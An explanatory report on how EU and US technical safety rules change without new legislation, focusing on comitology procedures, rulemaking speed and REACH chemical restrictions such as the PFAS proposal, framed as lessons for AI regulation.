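# Updating technical rules without new legislation: lessons for AI safety from chemical, drug and medical device regulation

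## How a technical rule can change without a new law

Laws that protect health and safety usually have two layers. The legislature writes a general duty, such as a duty to sell only safe toys, and technical rules specify what that duty requires, for example through a limit, a test, an entry on a list or a warning. How hard a technical rule is to change depends heavily on where the legislature put it.

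Suppose EU lawmakers limit the amount of lead in toy paint. If the limit is in an article of the law, lowering it takes another law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has to propose one, and the European Parliament and the Council (where national ministers sit) both have to adopt the same text. If either doesn't act on the proposal, the old limit stays in force. Lawmakers could instead put the limit in an annex, a technical appendix, and empower the Commission to amend it. In the simplest version of that arrangement, the Commission writes the lower limit itself, and it becomes law unless a majority in Parliament or the Council objects before the deadline.

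In practice, an annex tends to be easier to change than a statute. Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, records 90 measures adopted in 2018 under the procedure that governs many older annexes, and one veto. According to the same site, a February 2017 Commission proposal for a few targeted changes to a statute was blocked in negotiations between the institutions. This comparison makes annexes look a little easier to change than they are, since legislators keep the most contested questions for themselves. Still, regulation of chemicals, medicines and medical devices has relied for decades on delegated powers to set technical details, and the EU's AI Act now gives the Commission similar powers over some of the Act's thresholds.

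### Why legislatures delegate

Parliaments delegate rule-making partly because they could not debate every rule themselves. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) cites estimates that agency officials write more than 90 per cent of modern American laws, and the European Commission counted 1,631 of its own delegated and implementing acts in 2016.

*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (Marchant, 2011) describes what legal scholars call the pacing problem, in which technologies develop faster and faster while legislation, regulation and litigation, if anything, slow down. Some technologies then fall under obsolete rules and others under no meaningful rules. Delegation is meant to help by moving the detail to a body that can act without waiting for a legislature. This works only if that body's own procedure is quick, and the chapter calls agency rulemaking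 "frequently ossified".

### Three procedures for the Commission

A delegated act, which the Commission writes and adopts, amends or supplements a law. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (consolidated text, European Union, 2016) limits such acts to "non-essential elements" of the parent law, which must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. The parent law can let either Parliament or the Council object to an act within a fixed period, and can also let either revoke the power. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to do so, and the Council needs a qualified majority, normally 55 per cent of member states with 65 per cent of the population. The treaty lists no grounds for an objection, so either can object simply because it disagrees with the act.

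A court can enforce the "non-essential" limit. *The legal framework for delegated and implementing powers* (Chamon, 2021) treats it as a test that the EU courts apply alongside a separate requirement that the delegation be specific. An opponent of a new annex entry can therefore argue that the Commission decided a question that belonged to the legislature.

Implementing acts, under Article 291, do a different job: they set uniform conditions for applying a law. Here the main check is a committee of member-state officials, and Brussels calls the whole system of such committees comitology. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011) lays down the steps. For technical rules on health and safety the usual route is the "examination procedure":

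1. The Commission sends the committee a draft, normally at least 14 days before the meeting.
2. The committee votes by qualified majority. A vote in favour obliges the Commission to adopt the draft. A vote against stops it, though the Commission can return with an amended text or take the original to an appeal committee.
3. Often neither side reaches the majority, and the committee gives "no opinion". In many fields the Commission may then go ahead. On health and safety it may not, and has to amend the draft or appeal.
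4. If the appeal committee also reaches no opinion, the Commission may adopt the act.

Step 4 is more common than it looks. The appeal committee considered 12 drafts in 2018 and gave no opinion on any of them, according to Parltrack. The Commission adopted 11. When member states are divided, a procedure that formally gives them control can leave the Commission with both the decision and the blame for it.

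Parliament has little say over implementing acts. It can tell the Commission that a draft exceeds the powers in the parent law, and the Commission must then review the draft but can keep it. Where the parent law allows, the Commission can also adopt an urgent act that applies at once, normally for up to six months, and must then submit it to the committee within 14 days. Under the examination procedure, if the committee votes against the act, the Commission must repeal it immediately.

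The third route, the regulatory procedure with scrutiny, is older, dating from a 2006 amendment to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 1999/468/EC* (1999). The 2011 regulation repealed that decision but preserved this procedure for existing laws that refer to it, so it still governs the annexes of REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. If the committee approves a draft by qualified majority, Parliament and the Council then have three months to veto it. Unlike an objection to a delegated act, a veto must rest on one of a few grounds: the draft exceeds the Commission's powers, conflicts with the aim or content of the parent law, or breaches subsidiarity or proportionality (roughly, the EU should leave alone what member states can do well enough, and should do no more than the aim requires). Disagreement about the science is not one of these grounds, although a determined majority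 could still try to argue that the draft is disproportionate.

If the committee rejects the draft or gives no opinion, the Commission sends a proposal to the Council, which has two months to block it by qualified majority. Parliament can still oppose the proposal within four months of receiving it. In urgent cases, where the parent law allows, a measure the committee has approved applies immediately but can still be vetoed within a month. Even after a veto, the Commission may keep the measure in force provisionally on health, safety or environmental grounds.

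These deadlines are short, and they all start once a draft exists. The decision sets no limit on how long the Commission may take to write one.

### Standards, guidance and decisions on single products

Some technical rules come from outside government. In the EU, the Commission can ask a European standards body to write a harmonised standard. Experts, many of them from companies in the industry, draft and vote on it, and the Commission decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal. Once the standard is cited, a manufacturer that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. Manufacturers may use a different method but have to show that it works. Under some laws, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" when standards are missing or inadequate.

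Guidance is even less formal. An agency publishes its interpretation of a duty and can change it without a committee vote. Guidance does not formally bind companies, but few want to test that by ignoring it. The drawback is that an agency can issue guidance without the comment period and explanation that a binding rule would need.

An authority can also leave the general rules alone and change what it requires of one product, such as the conditions on a licence or the warnings on a medicine's label. General rules apply to everyone they cover, including firms that have yet to enter the market, whereas a single-product decision takes effect when the authority notifies the party it is addressed to, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Such a decision can be quick, and it involves one file and one main opponent, who usually holds most of the data. But it leaves the requirements for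 competitors' products unchanged until someone repeats the process for them, and outsiders have less chance to follow it.

Narrow decisions can still be contentious. When the European Commission reviewed votes on authorising individual genetically modified foods and feeds, it found that member states had never reached a qualified majority for or against one. Every vote, including those on appeal, ended in "no opinion". Member states were treating decisions about single products, such as one maize variety, as votes on genetic modification in general.

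A REACH restriction binds everyone who sells the substance, whereas a new warning on a medicine may bind only one company. This difference in scope partly explains why the medicines system is faster, so comparing the two systems' speeds without mentioning it would be misleading.

### American rulemaking and the ossification dispute

In the United States, agencies usually make general rules through notice and comment, under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, takes written comments from the public, and issues a final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. The final rule has the force of law without a vote in Congress. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, reviews important proposals, and a court can set a rule aside as "arbitrary or capricious". From around 1970, federal judges applied that standard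 more strictly, through what lawyers call hard look review. They expected agencies to explain their rules in detail, give reasons for departing from past decisions, and discuss alternatives.

McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, argued that such additions had made rulemaking so burdensome that agencies were looking for less participatory ways to regulate. Administrative lawyers came to treat this "ossification thesis" almost as orthodoxy, largely on the basis of case studies.

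Yackee and Yackee collected the Department of the Interior's notice-and-comment rules from 1950 to 1990 and compared the time from proposal to final rule before and after the end of 1975. The department finished about 80 per cent of the earlier proposals within 200 days but only about 40 per cent of the later ones, and the share finished within a year fell from roughly 90 to 65 per cent. Yet the annual number of rules rose by more than half, the share of proposals that became rules barely changed (89 against 88 per cent), and only 17 proposals took five years or longer. The extra time also allowed fuller replies to comments. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014, and much of the added text answered comments that the service would once have dismissed in a sentence.

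Other studies had similar results. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) found little sign of ossification in federal rules from 1983 to 2006. *In Search of Slowness* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) describes a study of 150 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules that found almost no link between White House review and how long rulemaking took. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025) surveyed 1,460 state agency leaders and again concluded that fears of ossification may be exaggerated.

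Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the Interior study left out the time agencies spend on a rule before they publish a proposal. Agencies do most of the work in that period, because courts strike down final rules that the proposal did not foreshadow. A study of 90 EPA rulemakings on toxic air pollutants found that they took an average of four years before the proposal and a year and a half after it. Applying that ratio, Pierce estimated that an Interior rule that took two years after the proposal took more than seven years in total. Pierce also objected that the study covered the wrong rules, because the ossification thesis had only ever been about rules with high stakes, of which the federal government issues around a hundred a year.

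The extrapolation is shaky because nothing suggests that a rule on park signs needs as much preparation as a limit on toxic emissions. Pierce also concedes that most studies of high-stakes rules cover one case or a handful. But the narrower claim about high-stakes rules looks right, and the Interior data offer some support for it. The Fish and Wildlife Service finished nearly all its ordinary rules within a year of proposal, but fewer than 60 per cent of those under the Endangered Species Act, where the science is harder and landowners resist. A safety requirement that could delay a valuable product belongs with the contested rules, so averages over routine ones are a poor guide to how long it would take.

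### Rules designed for review

Having the power to update a rule does not ensure that anyone will use it. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for American programmes with updating built in. They used the term "planned adaptation" only for programmes that combine a prior commitment to re-evaluate a policy from scratch with a systematic effort to gather new evidence for the re-evaluation. Of the 32 initiatives they examined, five qualified. Six of the others were promises to review rules every few years, but nobody could confirm that these had led to a review. The highway safety agency also failed to qualify. It actively studied the effects of its old rules, but its staff knew of no case where it had used a study to change one.

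The most complete success was the programme for national air quality standards. Since amendments in 1977, the Clean Air Act has required a new scientific review of each standard every five years. EPA scientists summarise the research and an outside committee checks the summary before policy officials consider a new limit. The particulate standard changed three times between 1980 and the article's publication. It once covered total suspended particles, but as studies linked the harm to smaller particles, the agency moved to those under 10 micrometres and later to those under 2.5. Congress also paid for research aimed at the coming reviews, since scientists and funders have little reason to study a question the regulator considers settled.

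Even here the EPA missed its five-year deadlines, and several reviews began only after lawsuits and court orders. A review date seems to need somebody outside the agency who can enforce it. McCray and colleagues also noticed that the pressure for planned adaptation had generally come from outside the agencies. Officials worry about looking inconsistent and about enforcing a rule they may soon relax, and companies may prefer a poor but stable rule to a better one that keeps changing. Participants at a 2016 conference, written up in IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018), later applied planned adaptation to autonomous cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

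### Measuring speed, capture and evidence

**Speed.** Given Pierce's objection, timing should start on the date of the first public document in which someone able to launch the procedure, or entitled to request it, records that the existing rule may be inadequate. That might be a regulator's notice that it is studying a substance, or a company's application. Timing should end on the day companies have to comply, which can be years after adoption if the rule has a transition period. The time from formal proposal to adoption is worth recording separately, because most legal deadlines apply to it. Unfinished and abandoned changes should be counted too, because a system that finishes its easy cases and drops the hard ones will look fast on timings alone. Yackee and Yackee reasonably left withdrawn proposals out of their timings and reported them separately.

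**Capture** means steering a rule toward the interests of the regulated industry and away from the law's public purpose. An outcome that industry likes is weak evidence of capture, since industry is sometimes right. The drafting history gives better evidence, because it can show who wrote the first text, who paid the writers, who had a vote, and who attended closed meetings. The most telling sign is a draft that moves toward a position companies had submitted, with no published evidence to explain the change. Delay can also be capture if firms that profit from the old rule keep winning extensions or withhold data the authority needs.

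**The evidence threshold** is how much proof of harm or risk an authority needs before it may change a rule, and who must supply that proof. The same incomplete data can lead to opposite results depending on whether the company must prove safety or the regulator must prove harm. The threshold can change while the wording of the legal test stays the same, as it did when American judges raised it under hard look review. The wording therefore has to be compared with practice: which studies the authority held on the day it acted, whether it or the company had to produce them, and what happened to changes that a court or committee thought poorly supported.

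## Banning or limiting a chemical: REACH Annex XVII and the PFAS proposal

The EU adopted REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) as its main chemicals law in 2006. Companies that make or import a chemical in quantity must register it and provide data on its hazards and uses. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) manages the system. If companies are not adequately controlling a chemical's risks, the EU can add a restriction to Annex XVII that bans the substance or limits how anyone may make, sell or use it. According to the European Commission, restrictions apply to imports as well as European production and can cover substances that nobody has to register.

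Some restrictions are very broad, like the 2023 one on microplastics that manufacturers add to products such as cosmetics and detergents. Others are narrow, like the one that since April 2026 has limited a group of carcinogens called PAHs to 50 milligrams per kilogram in clay targets for sport shooting. Both went through the standard procedure in Article 68(1).

### From notice to restriction

Hermann, Duguy and colleagues (2026), in *Restrictions Roadblock report*, a study for two campaign groups, the European Environmental Bureau and ClientEarth, set out the stages and their time limits:

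1. **Notice.** A member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request, announces in a public register that it intends to propose a restriction.
2. **Dossier.** The proposer has 12 months to submit the evidence of risk and the case for acting across the EU. ECHA checks that the dossier is complete and opens a public consultation, in which anyone may comment.
3. **Opinions.** ECHA's Risk Assessment Committee (RAC) has nine months to assess the hazards, emissions and risks. Its Socio-Economic Analysis Committee (SEAC) has 12 months, extendable by three, to assess costs, alternatives and proportionality.
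4. **Draft.** The Commission has three months to draft the change to Annex XVII. It may depart from the opinions, but must then attach a detailed explanation.
5. **Vote.** Member-state officials in the REACH Committee vote on the draft by qualified majority.
6. **Scrutiny.** Parliament and the Council have three months to veto the draft on the limited grounds that the regulatory procedure with scrutiny allows. If neither does, the Commission adopts it.

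Hermann and colleagues put the maximum for a normal restriction at 30 months. This is the sum of the time limits for the dossier, the opinions, the draft and the scrutiny, and it includes no time for the vote. In 2023, Commission officials told staff of the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that the REACH Committee has no deadline for finishing its negotiations. A restriction can therefore take longer than 30 months without anyone missing a legal deadline.

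REACH also has faster routes. One, for carcinogens and similar substances in consumer goods, skips the dossier and the committee opinions. Another is a safeguard clause for emergencies that lets a government restrict a substance in its own country first. The Commission must decide within 60 days whether to authorise the measure, and the government then has three months to prepare a proposal for an EU-wide restriction.

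Only France has used the safeguard clause, and only twice. In June 2019 the Commission authorised a French measure against certain wood treated with creosote, a carcinogenic preservative. France later proposed an EU-wide restriction on reusing such wood, but had to withdraw and resubmit the dossier. The emergency measure was quick, but the Commission did not present a draft of the permanent rule until February 2026, more than six years after authorising the French measure.

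### Proving an unacceptable risk

Article 68(1) permits a restriction when a substance poses an "unacceptable risk" to health or the environment that needs action across the EU. The decision must also consider the restriction's socio-economic impact, including whether alternatives exist. REACH sets no numerical threshold for unacceptable risk. The authorities proposing a restriction must justify it, and companies can normally keep selling the substance in the meantime.

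A proposed restriction can fail because the data are poor. In 2020 France proposed limits on dioxins, formaldehyde and other toxic residues in disposable nappies, which about 14.5 million babies and infants in Europe wear. RAC found the risk assessment too uncertain to conclude that the residues were dangerous, though it did not rule out a risk. ECHA's opinion was negative, and the Commission formally ended the procedure in March 2026.

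A proposal can succeed despite uncertainty. When Germany proposed restricting PFHxA, a very persistent chemical in rain jackets and pizza boxes, RAC could estimate total emissions only in certain sectors. It still concluded that widespread uses would inevitably release the chemical, which is almost impossible to remove from drinking water. The EU adopted a restriction in 2024. Authorities seem to need less precise evidence of exposure when a substance stays in the environment and builds up.

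They also need evidence about cost. In a proposal on formaldehyde, RAC recommended a stricter emission limit than the one in ECHA's dossier, so SEAC lacked the data to work out what the stricter limit would cost. SEAC tried to fill the gap with information from the consultation, but the two committees' opinions did not clearly support a single limit. Commission officials told the Ombudsman's staff that the Commission then had to do its own extensive assessment.

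### Thirty months in law, four to six years in practice

The table compares how long completed restrictions took with the legal time limits, using dates that Hermann and colleagues collected. It covers the clay target restriction and two restrictions on PFAS, the large family of persistent "forever chemicals" that includes PFHxA. All figures are in months, rounded.

| Stage | Legal limit | PAHs in clay targets | PFHxA | PFAS in firefighting foams |
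|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to start of committee review | 12 | 5 | 12 | 18 |
| Start of review to final opinions | 12 (15 if extended) | 12 | 24 | 14 |
| Opinions to Commission draft | 3 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Draft to member-state approval | none | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Approval to adoption | 3 for scrutiny | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Notice to adoption | about 30 | 45 | 69 | 60 |

Each time, the Commission took about 18 months to produce a draft, six times its limit. The clay-target case is the most revealing because it should have been easy. ECHA's committees finished on time, manufacturers already sold PAH-free targets, and the new limit matched existing rules in the sport. Manufacturers then had another year to comply, so the limit applied four years and nine months after the first notice.

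In April 2022 the Commission tried to speed up the process with its Restrictions Roadmap, a rolling list of hazardous substances that it planned to restrict, often in groups. On 1 April 2026 Hermann and colleagues checked public registers for the status of the 22 files that the Roadmap described as already under way or expected soon. They measured how far the Commission had exceeded its three-month deadline for a draft. If there was still no draft, they counted the delay up to 1 April.

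Work had not started on seven of the 22 files, and another seven were waiting for a Commission draft or a member-state vote. The Commission had never met its time limit, and the average overrun was 25.3 months. ECHA's committees came much closer to meeting their own limit. Judging by the study's dates, they took between about a year and 15 months to review ten of the 12 files they had finished.

The authors work for groups that campaign for stricter chemical controls, and their report is inconsistent in places. It counts six adopted restrictions in some places and five in another. The sixth appears to be the nappy file, which ended without a restriction. The shortest overrun is 13 months in one passage and 14 in another. The report also gives 25.3 months as the average overrun for the five adopted restrictions, but their listed overruns average 20.8. The higher figure matches the average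 for all 11 files in the "under way" group with a listed overrun, including unfinished ones. These slips don't overturn the main finding, since the median overrun for those 11 files is still 23 months.

The claim that the delays caused nearly 100,000 tonnes of pollution is more dramatic but weaker. About 86 per cent of the total is lead from shooting and fishing. The calculation also assumes that a timely restriction would have stopped all of this pollution immediately, although restrictions often have exemptions and transition periods.

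The Commission, by contrast, reported in July 2026 that 11 restrictions had been adopted since 2022 and six more were in the final stages, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026). Part of the gap arises because Hermann and colleagues left out of their statistics older files that were already well advanced when the Roadmap appeared. Three of those files became restrictions, including the one on microplastics. A count of adoptions also doesn't show how long each one took.

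The Commission's figures show shorter delays than the campaigners' do, but the average is still well over the deadline. The European Commission's *Reply by the Commission to the European Ombudsman's Own initiative inquiry* gives an average of 9.9 months from receiving ECHA's opinions to presenting a draft, across 30 restrictions up to November 2023. The five slowest averaged 24.9 months, but the five fastest averaged three months, so the campaigners' description of the deadline as a myth is wrong for the longer history of REACH.

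The comparable figure from the Roadmap study is about 28 months, once the three months allowed are added to its overruns. One reason for the difference is that the Commission's average includes only files that had reached the REACH Committee, so files still waiting for a draft could not raise it. The Roadmap files are also more recent, and the Commission says that wider restrictions have made its work more complex, so drafting has probably slowed down as well.

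### Why the Commission takes so long

Two Commission departments share responsibility for REACH. The industry department writes the first draft and negotiates it with the environment department, which has different political objectives. Thirteen other services then comment, including the lawyers and the trade department. Commission staff attend ECHA's committee meetings as observers, but officials told the Ombudsman's staff that they cannot start the Commission's own process early because the committees' final opinions often differ significantly from the drafts.

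In its written reply, the Commission added that much of the timeline is outside its control and that court judgments have clarified what it must do before it restricts a substance. (The Ombudsman's later finding of maladministration concerned a sister procedure, applications for authorisation.)

These are good reasons to doubt that three months was ever realistic for a difficult file. They could easily explain why one might take six or nine months, but they explain the 18 months spent on clay targets much less convincingly.

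Member states also cause delays. The Commission presented a draft restriction on lead in ammunition and fishing tackle in February 2025, and member states were still discussing it more than a year later. Hermann and colleagues hold the Commission ultimately responsible because it leads the committee's work, but it cannot make member states form a qualified majority. Outsiders have trouble judging who is at fault. When someone asked how each country had voted on one restriction, the Commission refused to release the records, saying that disclosure would undermine a decision it had not yet made.

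### Restricting thousands of PFAS at once

PFAS repel water and grease and withstand heat, which makes them useful in frying pans, refrigeration, semiconductors and medical devices. Their carbon-fluorine bonds make them extremely slow to break down. Some are toxic to reproduction or interfere with the immune system. The Commission counts more than 10,000 of them, and about 1,400 are in production and use.

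When the EU restricts one PFAS, manufacturers can often switch to another with similar properties, a problem known as regrettable substitution. PFHxA became a common replacement for PFOA, a related chemical that the EU had already banned. Regulators then spent almost six years restricting PFHxA. Similarly, after the EU restricted bisphenol A in the thermal paper used for till receipts, it was replaced by bisphenol S, which studies have linked to similar toxic effects.

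Restricting the whole family removes that option. In July 2021 Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway gave notice that they would propose a "universal" restriction covering all PFAS and all uses except firefighting foams, which had a separate file. Their authorities had already been gathering evidence for more than a year, according to *Universal PFAS Restriction*, a page by the consultancy Blue Frog Scientific. They submitted the dossier in January 2023, about six months after the 12-month deadline.

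Grouping PFAS makes it easier to argue that they are hazardous. ECHA has too little data to assess most PFAS one by one, but they are all persistent. CDX's *EU PFAS Restriction* (2026) explains that RAC treated them as substances with no safe threshold, so any release counts as potentially harmful. The authorities could therefore base their case on persistence without proving that each chemical was toxic.

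The economic assessment doesn't get easier in the same way. A substitute for PFAS in raincoats doesn't help a chipmaker, so SEAC needs evidence on alternatives and costs for each use. The original dossier assessed 14 sectors in detail. The six-month consultation in 2023 drew more than 5,600 comments (de la Flor Tejero, 2026, *ECHA's update on the REACH restriction on PFAS*), and the updated dossier of June 2025 added eight more sectors.

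RAC adopted its final opinion on 2 March 2026, finding existing controls insufficient and supporting EU-wide action. The law firm CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations* reports that RAC also recommended conditions for any exemptions, including site-specific management plans, consumer labelling and reports of emissions to ECHA. Eight days later, SEAC agreed a draft opinion that favoured exemptions for uses where an immediate ban would do more harm than good. After another 60-day consultation, SEAC adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026. The committee stage had taken 44 months, although the legal maximum is 15.

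The Commission must now draft the restriction, which then goes to a member-state vote and three months of scrutiny. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that new legislation is due in early 2027. If the Commission meets its three-month drafting deadline, a draft could appear around then, but the restriction could not yet be in force. If drafting takes as long as it did for the average Roadmap file, the draft will arrive in 2029. The political attention on PFAS makes that delay less likely, though the vote could be difficult. In March 2026 Germany, which helped write the proposal, published a chemicals strategy that appears to reject a ban on the whole group, according to LexBlog. Germany supports exemptions, some with no time limit, and wants separate treatment for fluoropolymers, the plastics in the PFAS family. It has almost a fifth of the EU's population and therefore considerable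 weight in a qualified-majority vote.

For chemicals that replace one another as easily as PFAS do, a broad restriction looks better than a series of narrow ones, provided that regulators can still act on the most urgent uses while they wait for it. The two narrower PFAS restrictions took five years and almost six. The universal one had already taken more than five when ECHA finished its review, so it will be slower, perhaps by several years. But repeating a five-year procedure for one small group of PFAS after another would take far longer, and manufacturers could keep moving to the next group.

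### What the auditors found

That proviso has not held up well. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU approach to PFAS (“forever chemicals”)* (2026), special report 31/2026, found that nobody had started another EU procedure to restrict PFAS since the universal proposal. Some member states had stopped waiting and adopted stricter rules of their own. Hermann and colleagues describe a similar problem with the Roadmap: ECHA stopped recommending chemicals in some groups for other controls because a future restriction on those groups had been promised.

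The auditors examined the period from January 2020 to March 2026, visited Germany, Greece and the Netherlands, and surveyed authorities in all 27 member states. They concluded that the EU's procedures are complex, slow and poorly suited to PFAS, because PFAS are a large and growing family with varied uses, and data on many of them are missing. Assessing the hazards can take many years and still produce no clear answer. Restricting a PFAS takes five years on average, and companies often replace it with another PFAS.

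REACH is supposed to prevent the shortage of data by requiring companies to supply safety information before they sell a chemical, a principle known as "no data, no market". The European Court of Auditors found that this principle had remained largely theoretical for PFAS. A third of member states carried out no targeted checks on PFAS under chemicals law between 2020 and 2025, and such patchy enforcement may make even a finished restriction less effective than its wording suggests.

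The auditors recommended that the Commission and ECHA speed up the decision on the universal restriction by 2027, without prejudging the outcome, and streamline the procedures for harmful PFAS by 2029. Their report is strong evidence that the system is slow, but they did not examine the economic effects of restricting PFAS, so the report cannot show how much of the time spent on costs and exemptions was worthwhile.

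### Industry influence and late data

Hermann and colleagues accuse companies of deliberately withholding information while authorities prepare and assess a proposal. Once the file reaches the Commission, they say, companies send in new claims about high costs or poor alternatives, which the Commission has to spend time analysing. According to the study, the Commission itself cites late information from industry as a reason for delay.

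Companies have an incentive to delay restrictions. They know most about their own products and costs, authorities carry the burden of proof, and sales continue until a restriction applies. A company that expects a restriction can gain years of sales by making the evidence harder to assemble.

The study does not prove that companies withhold information deliberately. It names no company in making the charge and quotes no reply from industry. Late information can also have an innocent explanation. A firm may not know what a restriction will cost until it sees the exact wording, which the European Commission writes near the end. Suppliers may also know little about how their customers use a chemical, a problem that Commission officials described in the authorisation procedure. According to the Commission, unsolicited information from companies and others rarely changes the outcome of that procedure.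 This experience may not carry over to restrictions, where a single decision affects whole sectors. Proving intent would require finding studies or cost estimates that a company already had during the consultation but submitted only later.

The PFHxA restriction gives more concrete grounds for concern about capture. ECHA's committees supported a broad restriction with exemptions, but the Commission restricted only certain uses and dropped the proposed ban on manufacture. Hermann and colleagues say that the Commission never published the explanation that REACH requires when a draft departs from the committees' opinions. The Commission says that it concentrated on uses where companies were not controlling the risk, alternatives existed and costs were limited compared with the benefits. That is a legitimate reason under a test that includes socio-economic impact. But without a published explanation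 of each change, outsiders cannot easily tell whether evidence or lobbying led to it.

Hermann and colleagues want the EU to change REACH to make companies supply their information early. A firm deadline for evidence would give companies less reason to withhold it, though the Commission might then have to ignore a genuine cost that emerged after the deadline. Such a change looks unlikely soon. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* reports that the Commission suspended its wider reform of REACH in April 2026.

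## Rules triggered by a hazard finding: the Candidate List, Annex XIV and titanium dioxide

Before the EU restricts a chemical, authorities have to assess its risks, its uses and the cost of doing without it. Under other parts of EU chemicals law, if experts decide that a substance is hazardous, the companies that sell or use it take on duties that lawmakers set in advance.

A hazard is a substance's capacity to cause harm, whereas a risk also depends on how much of the substance reaches people or the environment. A toxic compound sealed inside a transistor is hazardous, but it poses little risk to the transistor's owner. Experts who only have to identify a hazard can skip most of the questions about exposure and cost that slow restrictions down.

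### The Candidate List

REACH's Candidate List names "substances of very high concern". They include chemicals that cause cancer, damage genes or harm reproduction (known together as CMRs), and chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things. Others qualify because they raise an equivalent level of concern, for instance by disrupting hormones. Article 59 of REACH, reproduced in reachonline.eu's *Identification of substances referred to in Article 57*, sets out how a substance gets onto the list:

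1. A member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request, prepares a dossier on the hazard. ECHA publishes a notice and invites comments.
2. The other member states and ECHA have 60 days to comment. If ECHA neither receives nor makes any comments, it lists the substance.
3. Otherwise ECHA has 15 days to send the dossier to its Member State Committee, made up of experts whom the governments appoint. If the committee agrees unanimously within 30 days, ECHA lists the substance.
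4. If the committee is divided, the Commission has three months from receiving its opinion to draft a decision, which then goes to the REACH Committee.

A single dissenting country therefore can't veto a listing, but it can move the decision from ECHA to a slower and more political procedure. When everyone agrees, the time limits for steps 2 and 3 add up to 105 days, whereas the restriction on clay targets took 45 months. This comparison somewhat overstates the Candidate List's advantage, because the 105 days exclude preparing the dossier and because listing a substance doesn't ban it.

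In December 2025 the committee agreed to list n-hexane, the first substance to qualify because it harms the nervous system, according to Transition Pathways' *ECHA's Member State Committee December meeting highlights*. Bisphenol AF went onto the list without the committee's involvement. Sweden's 2015 proposal to list HDDA, which causes skin allergies, failed because the evidence did not establish an equivalent level of concern.

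ECHA updates the Candidate List about twice a year. The list had 250 entries after the June 2025 update (Bureau Veritas, *Three new SVHC under REACH*) and 253 after the update on 4 February 2026 (Recyclingportal).

Listing immediately creates duties to provide information. If a finished object, such as a chair or a cable, contains more than 0.1 per cent of a listed substance by weight, the supplier must tell customers how to use it safely. Consumers can also ask whether a product contains such substances. Companies that sell the chemical itself must update its safety data sheet. Under REACH, producers and importers must notify ECHA within six months of objects that contain the substance, if the total amount of the substance in those objects exceeds one tonne a year. Turkchem's *ECHA Lists Two More Substances as SVHC* notes that EU waste law requires a separate notification to ECHA.

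None of this requires a company to stop using the substance. Because the immediate consequences are modest, governments have less reason to fight over each entry, which probably helps explain why the list grows steadily.

### Annex XIV and the sunset date

Annex XIV of REACH has stronger consequences than the Candidate List, because companies may use the substances on it only with permission. ECHA recommends substances from the Candidate List for Annex XIV, but the Commission decides which to add, under the same regulatory procedure with scrutiny that governs restrictions.

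Each entry in Annex XIV has a sunset date, after which nobody may sell or use the substance without an authorisation unless an exemption applies. To get an authorisation, a company must show that it adequately controls the risks, or that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risks and no suitable alternative exists. ECHA's committees RAC and SEAC give their opinions on the application. The Commission then has three months to draft a decision for the REACH Committee.

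This reverses the burden of proof that applies to restrictions. Under Annex XIV, gaps in the data are supposed to count against the company.

The Commission was slow to apply that principle, and two lawsuits forced it to do so. In 2019 the General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled an authorisation for lead-based pigments in a case brought by Sweden, because the Commission had not properly considered reliable information about alternatives. In 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled another authorisation at the European Parliament's request, because the applicant's data left too much uncertainty about the risk. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* summarises the case law as allowing the Commission to accept only "negligible" uncertainty when it grants an authorisation.

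### Delay still favours the applicant

A company that applies at least 18 months before the sunset date can keep using the substance until the Commission decides. There is a fair reason for this, since a company with a sound application might otherwise have to close a production line because officials were late. But an applicant who would eventually be refused can gain from every month of delay, and even one who would be approved avoids, in the meantime, any conditions or monitoring that the authorisation would impose.

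In inquiry OI/2/2023/MIK, the Ombudsman asked the Commission for figures on its delays and inspected 12 files. On average, the Commission had taken 14.5 months to draft a decision after receiving the committees' opinions, nearly five times the legal limit and longer than the 9.9 months it reported for restrictions. Some procedures ended within a year of the opinions, but others took more than 30 months, and the slowest took 54.

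In October 2024 the Ombudsman found maladministration and recommended that the Commission revise its internal procedures and promptly reject applications with too little information. ECHA's initial check established only whether, in the Commission's words, "all the boxes have been ticked". The Ombudsman was concerned that some companies might submit inadequate applications just to keep using a substance. The inspected files contained serious doubts that officials had left unresolved for long periods, but the Ombudsman did not show that any company had done this deliberately.

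The Commission replied in January 2025 and agreed to publish fuller records of REACH Committee meetings. It blamed the delays mainly on an unexpectedly large number of applications, disagreements between member states, and the work of reassessing pending files after the court judgments. It also said it could not reject many more applications, because RAC and SEAC had supported almost all of them and companies would sue.

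The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* closed the inquiry in June 2025 and upheld the finding of maladministration. It called the three-month limit feasible because the Commission works from comprehensive expert opinions. This is a little too optimistic, since officials do have to check the committees' work. According to the same decision, courts had annulled authorisations because the Commission followed favourable opinions without giving enough weight to their uncertainties. The better argument for the limit is that a serious gap in an application should lead to a quick refusal. If the applicant carries the burden of proof, the Commission doesn't have to spend a year trying to resolve the doubt.

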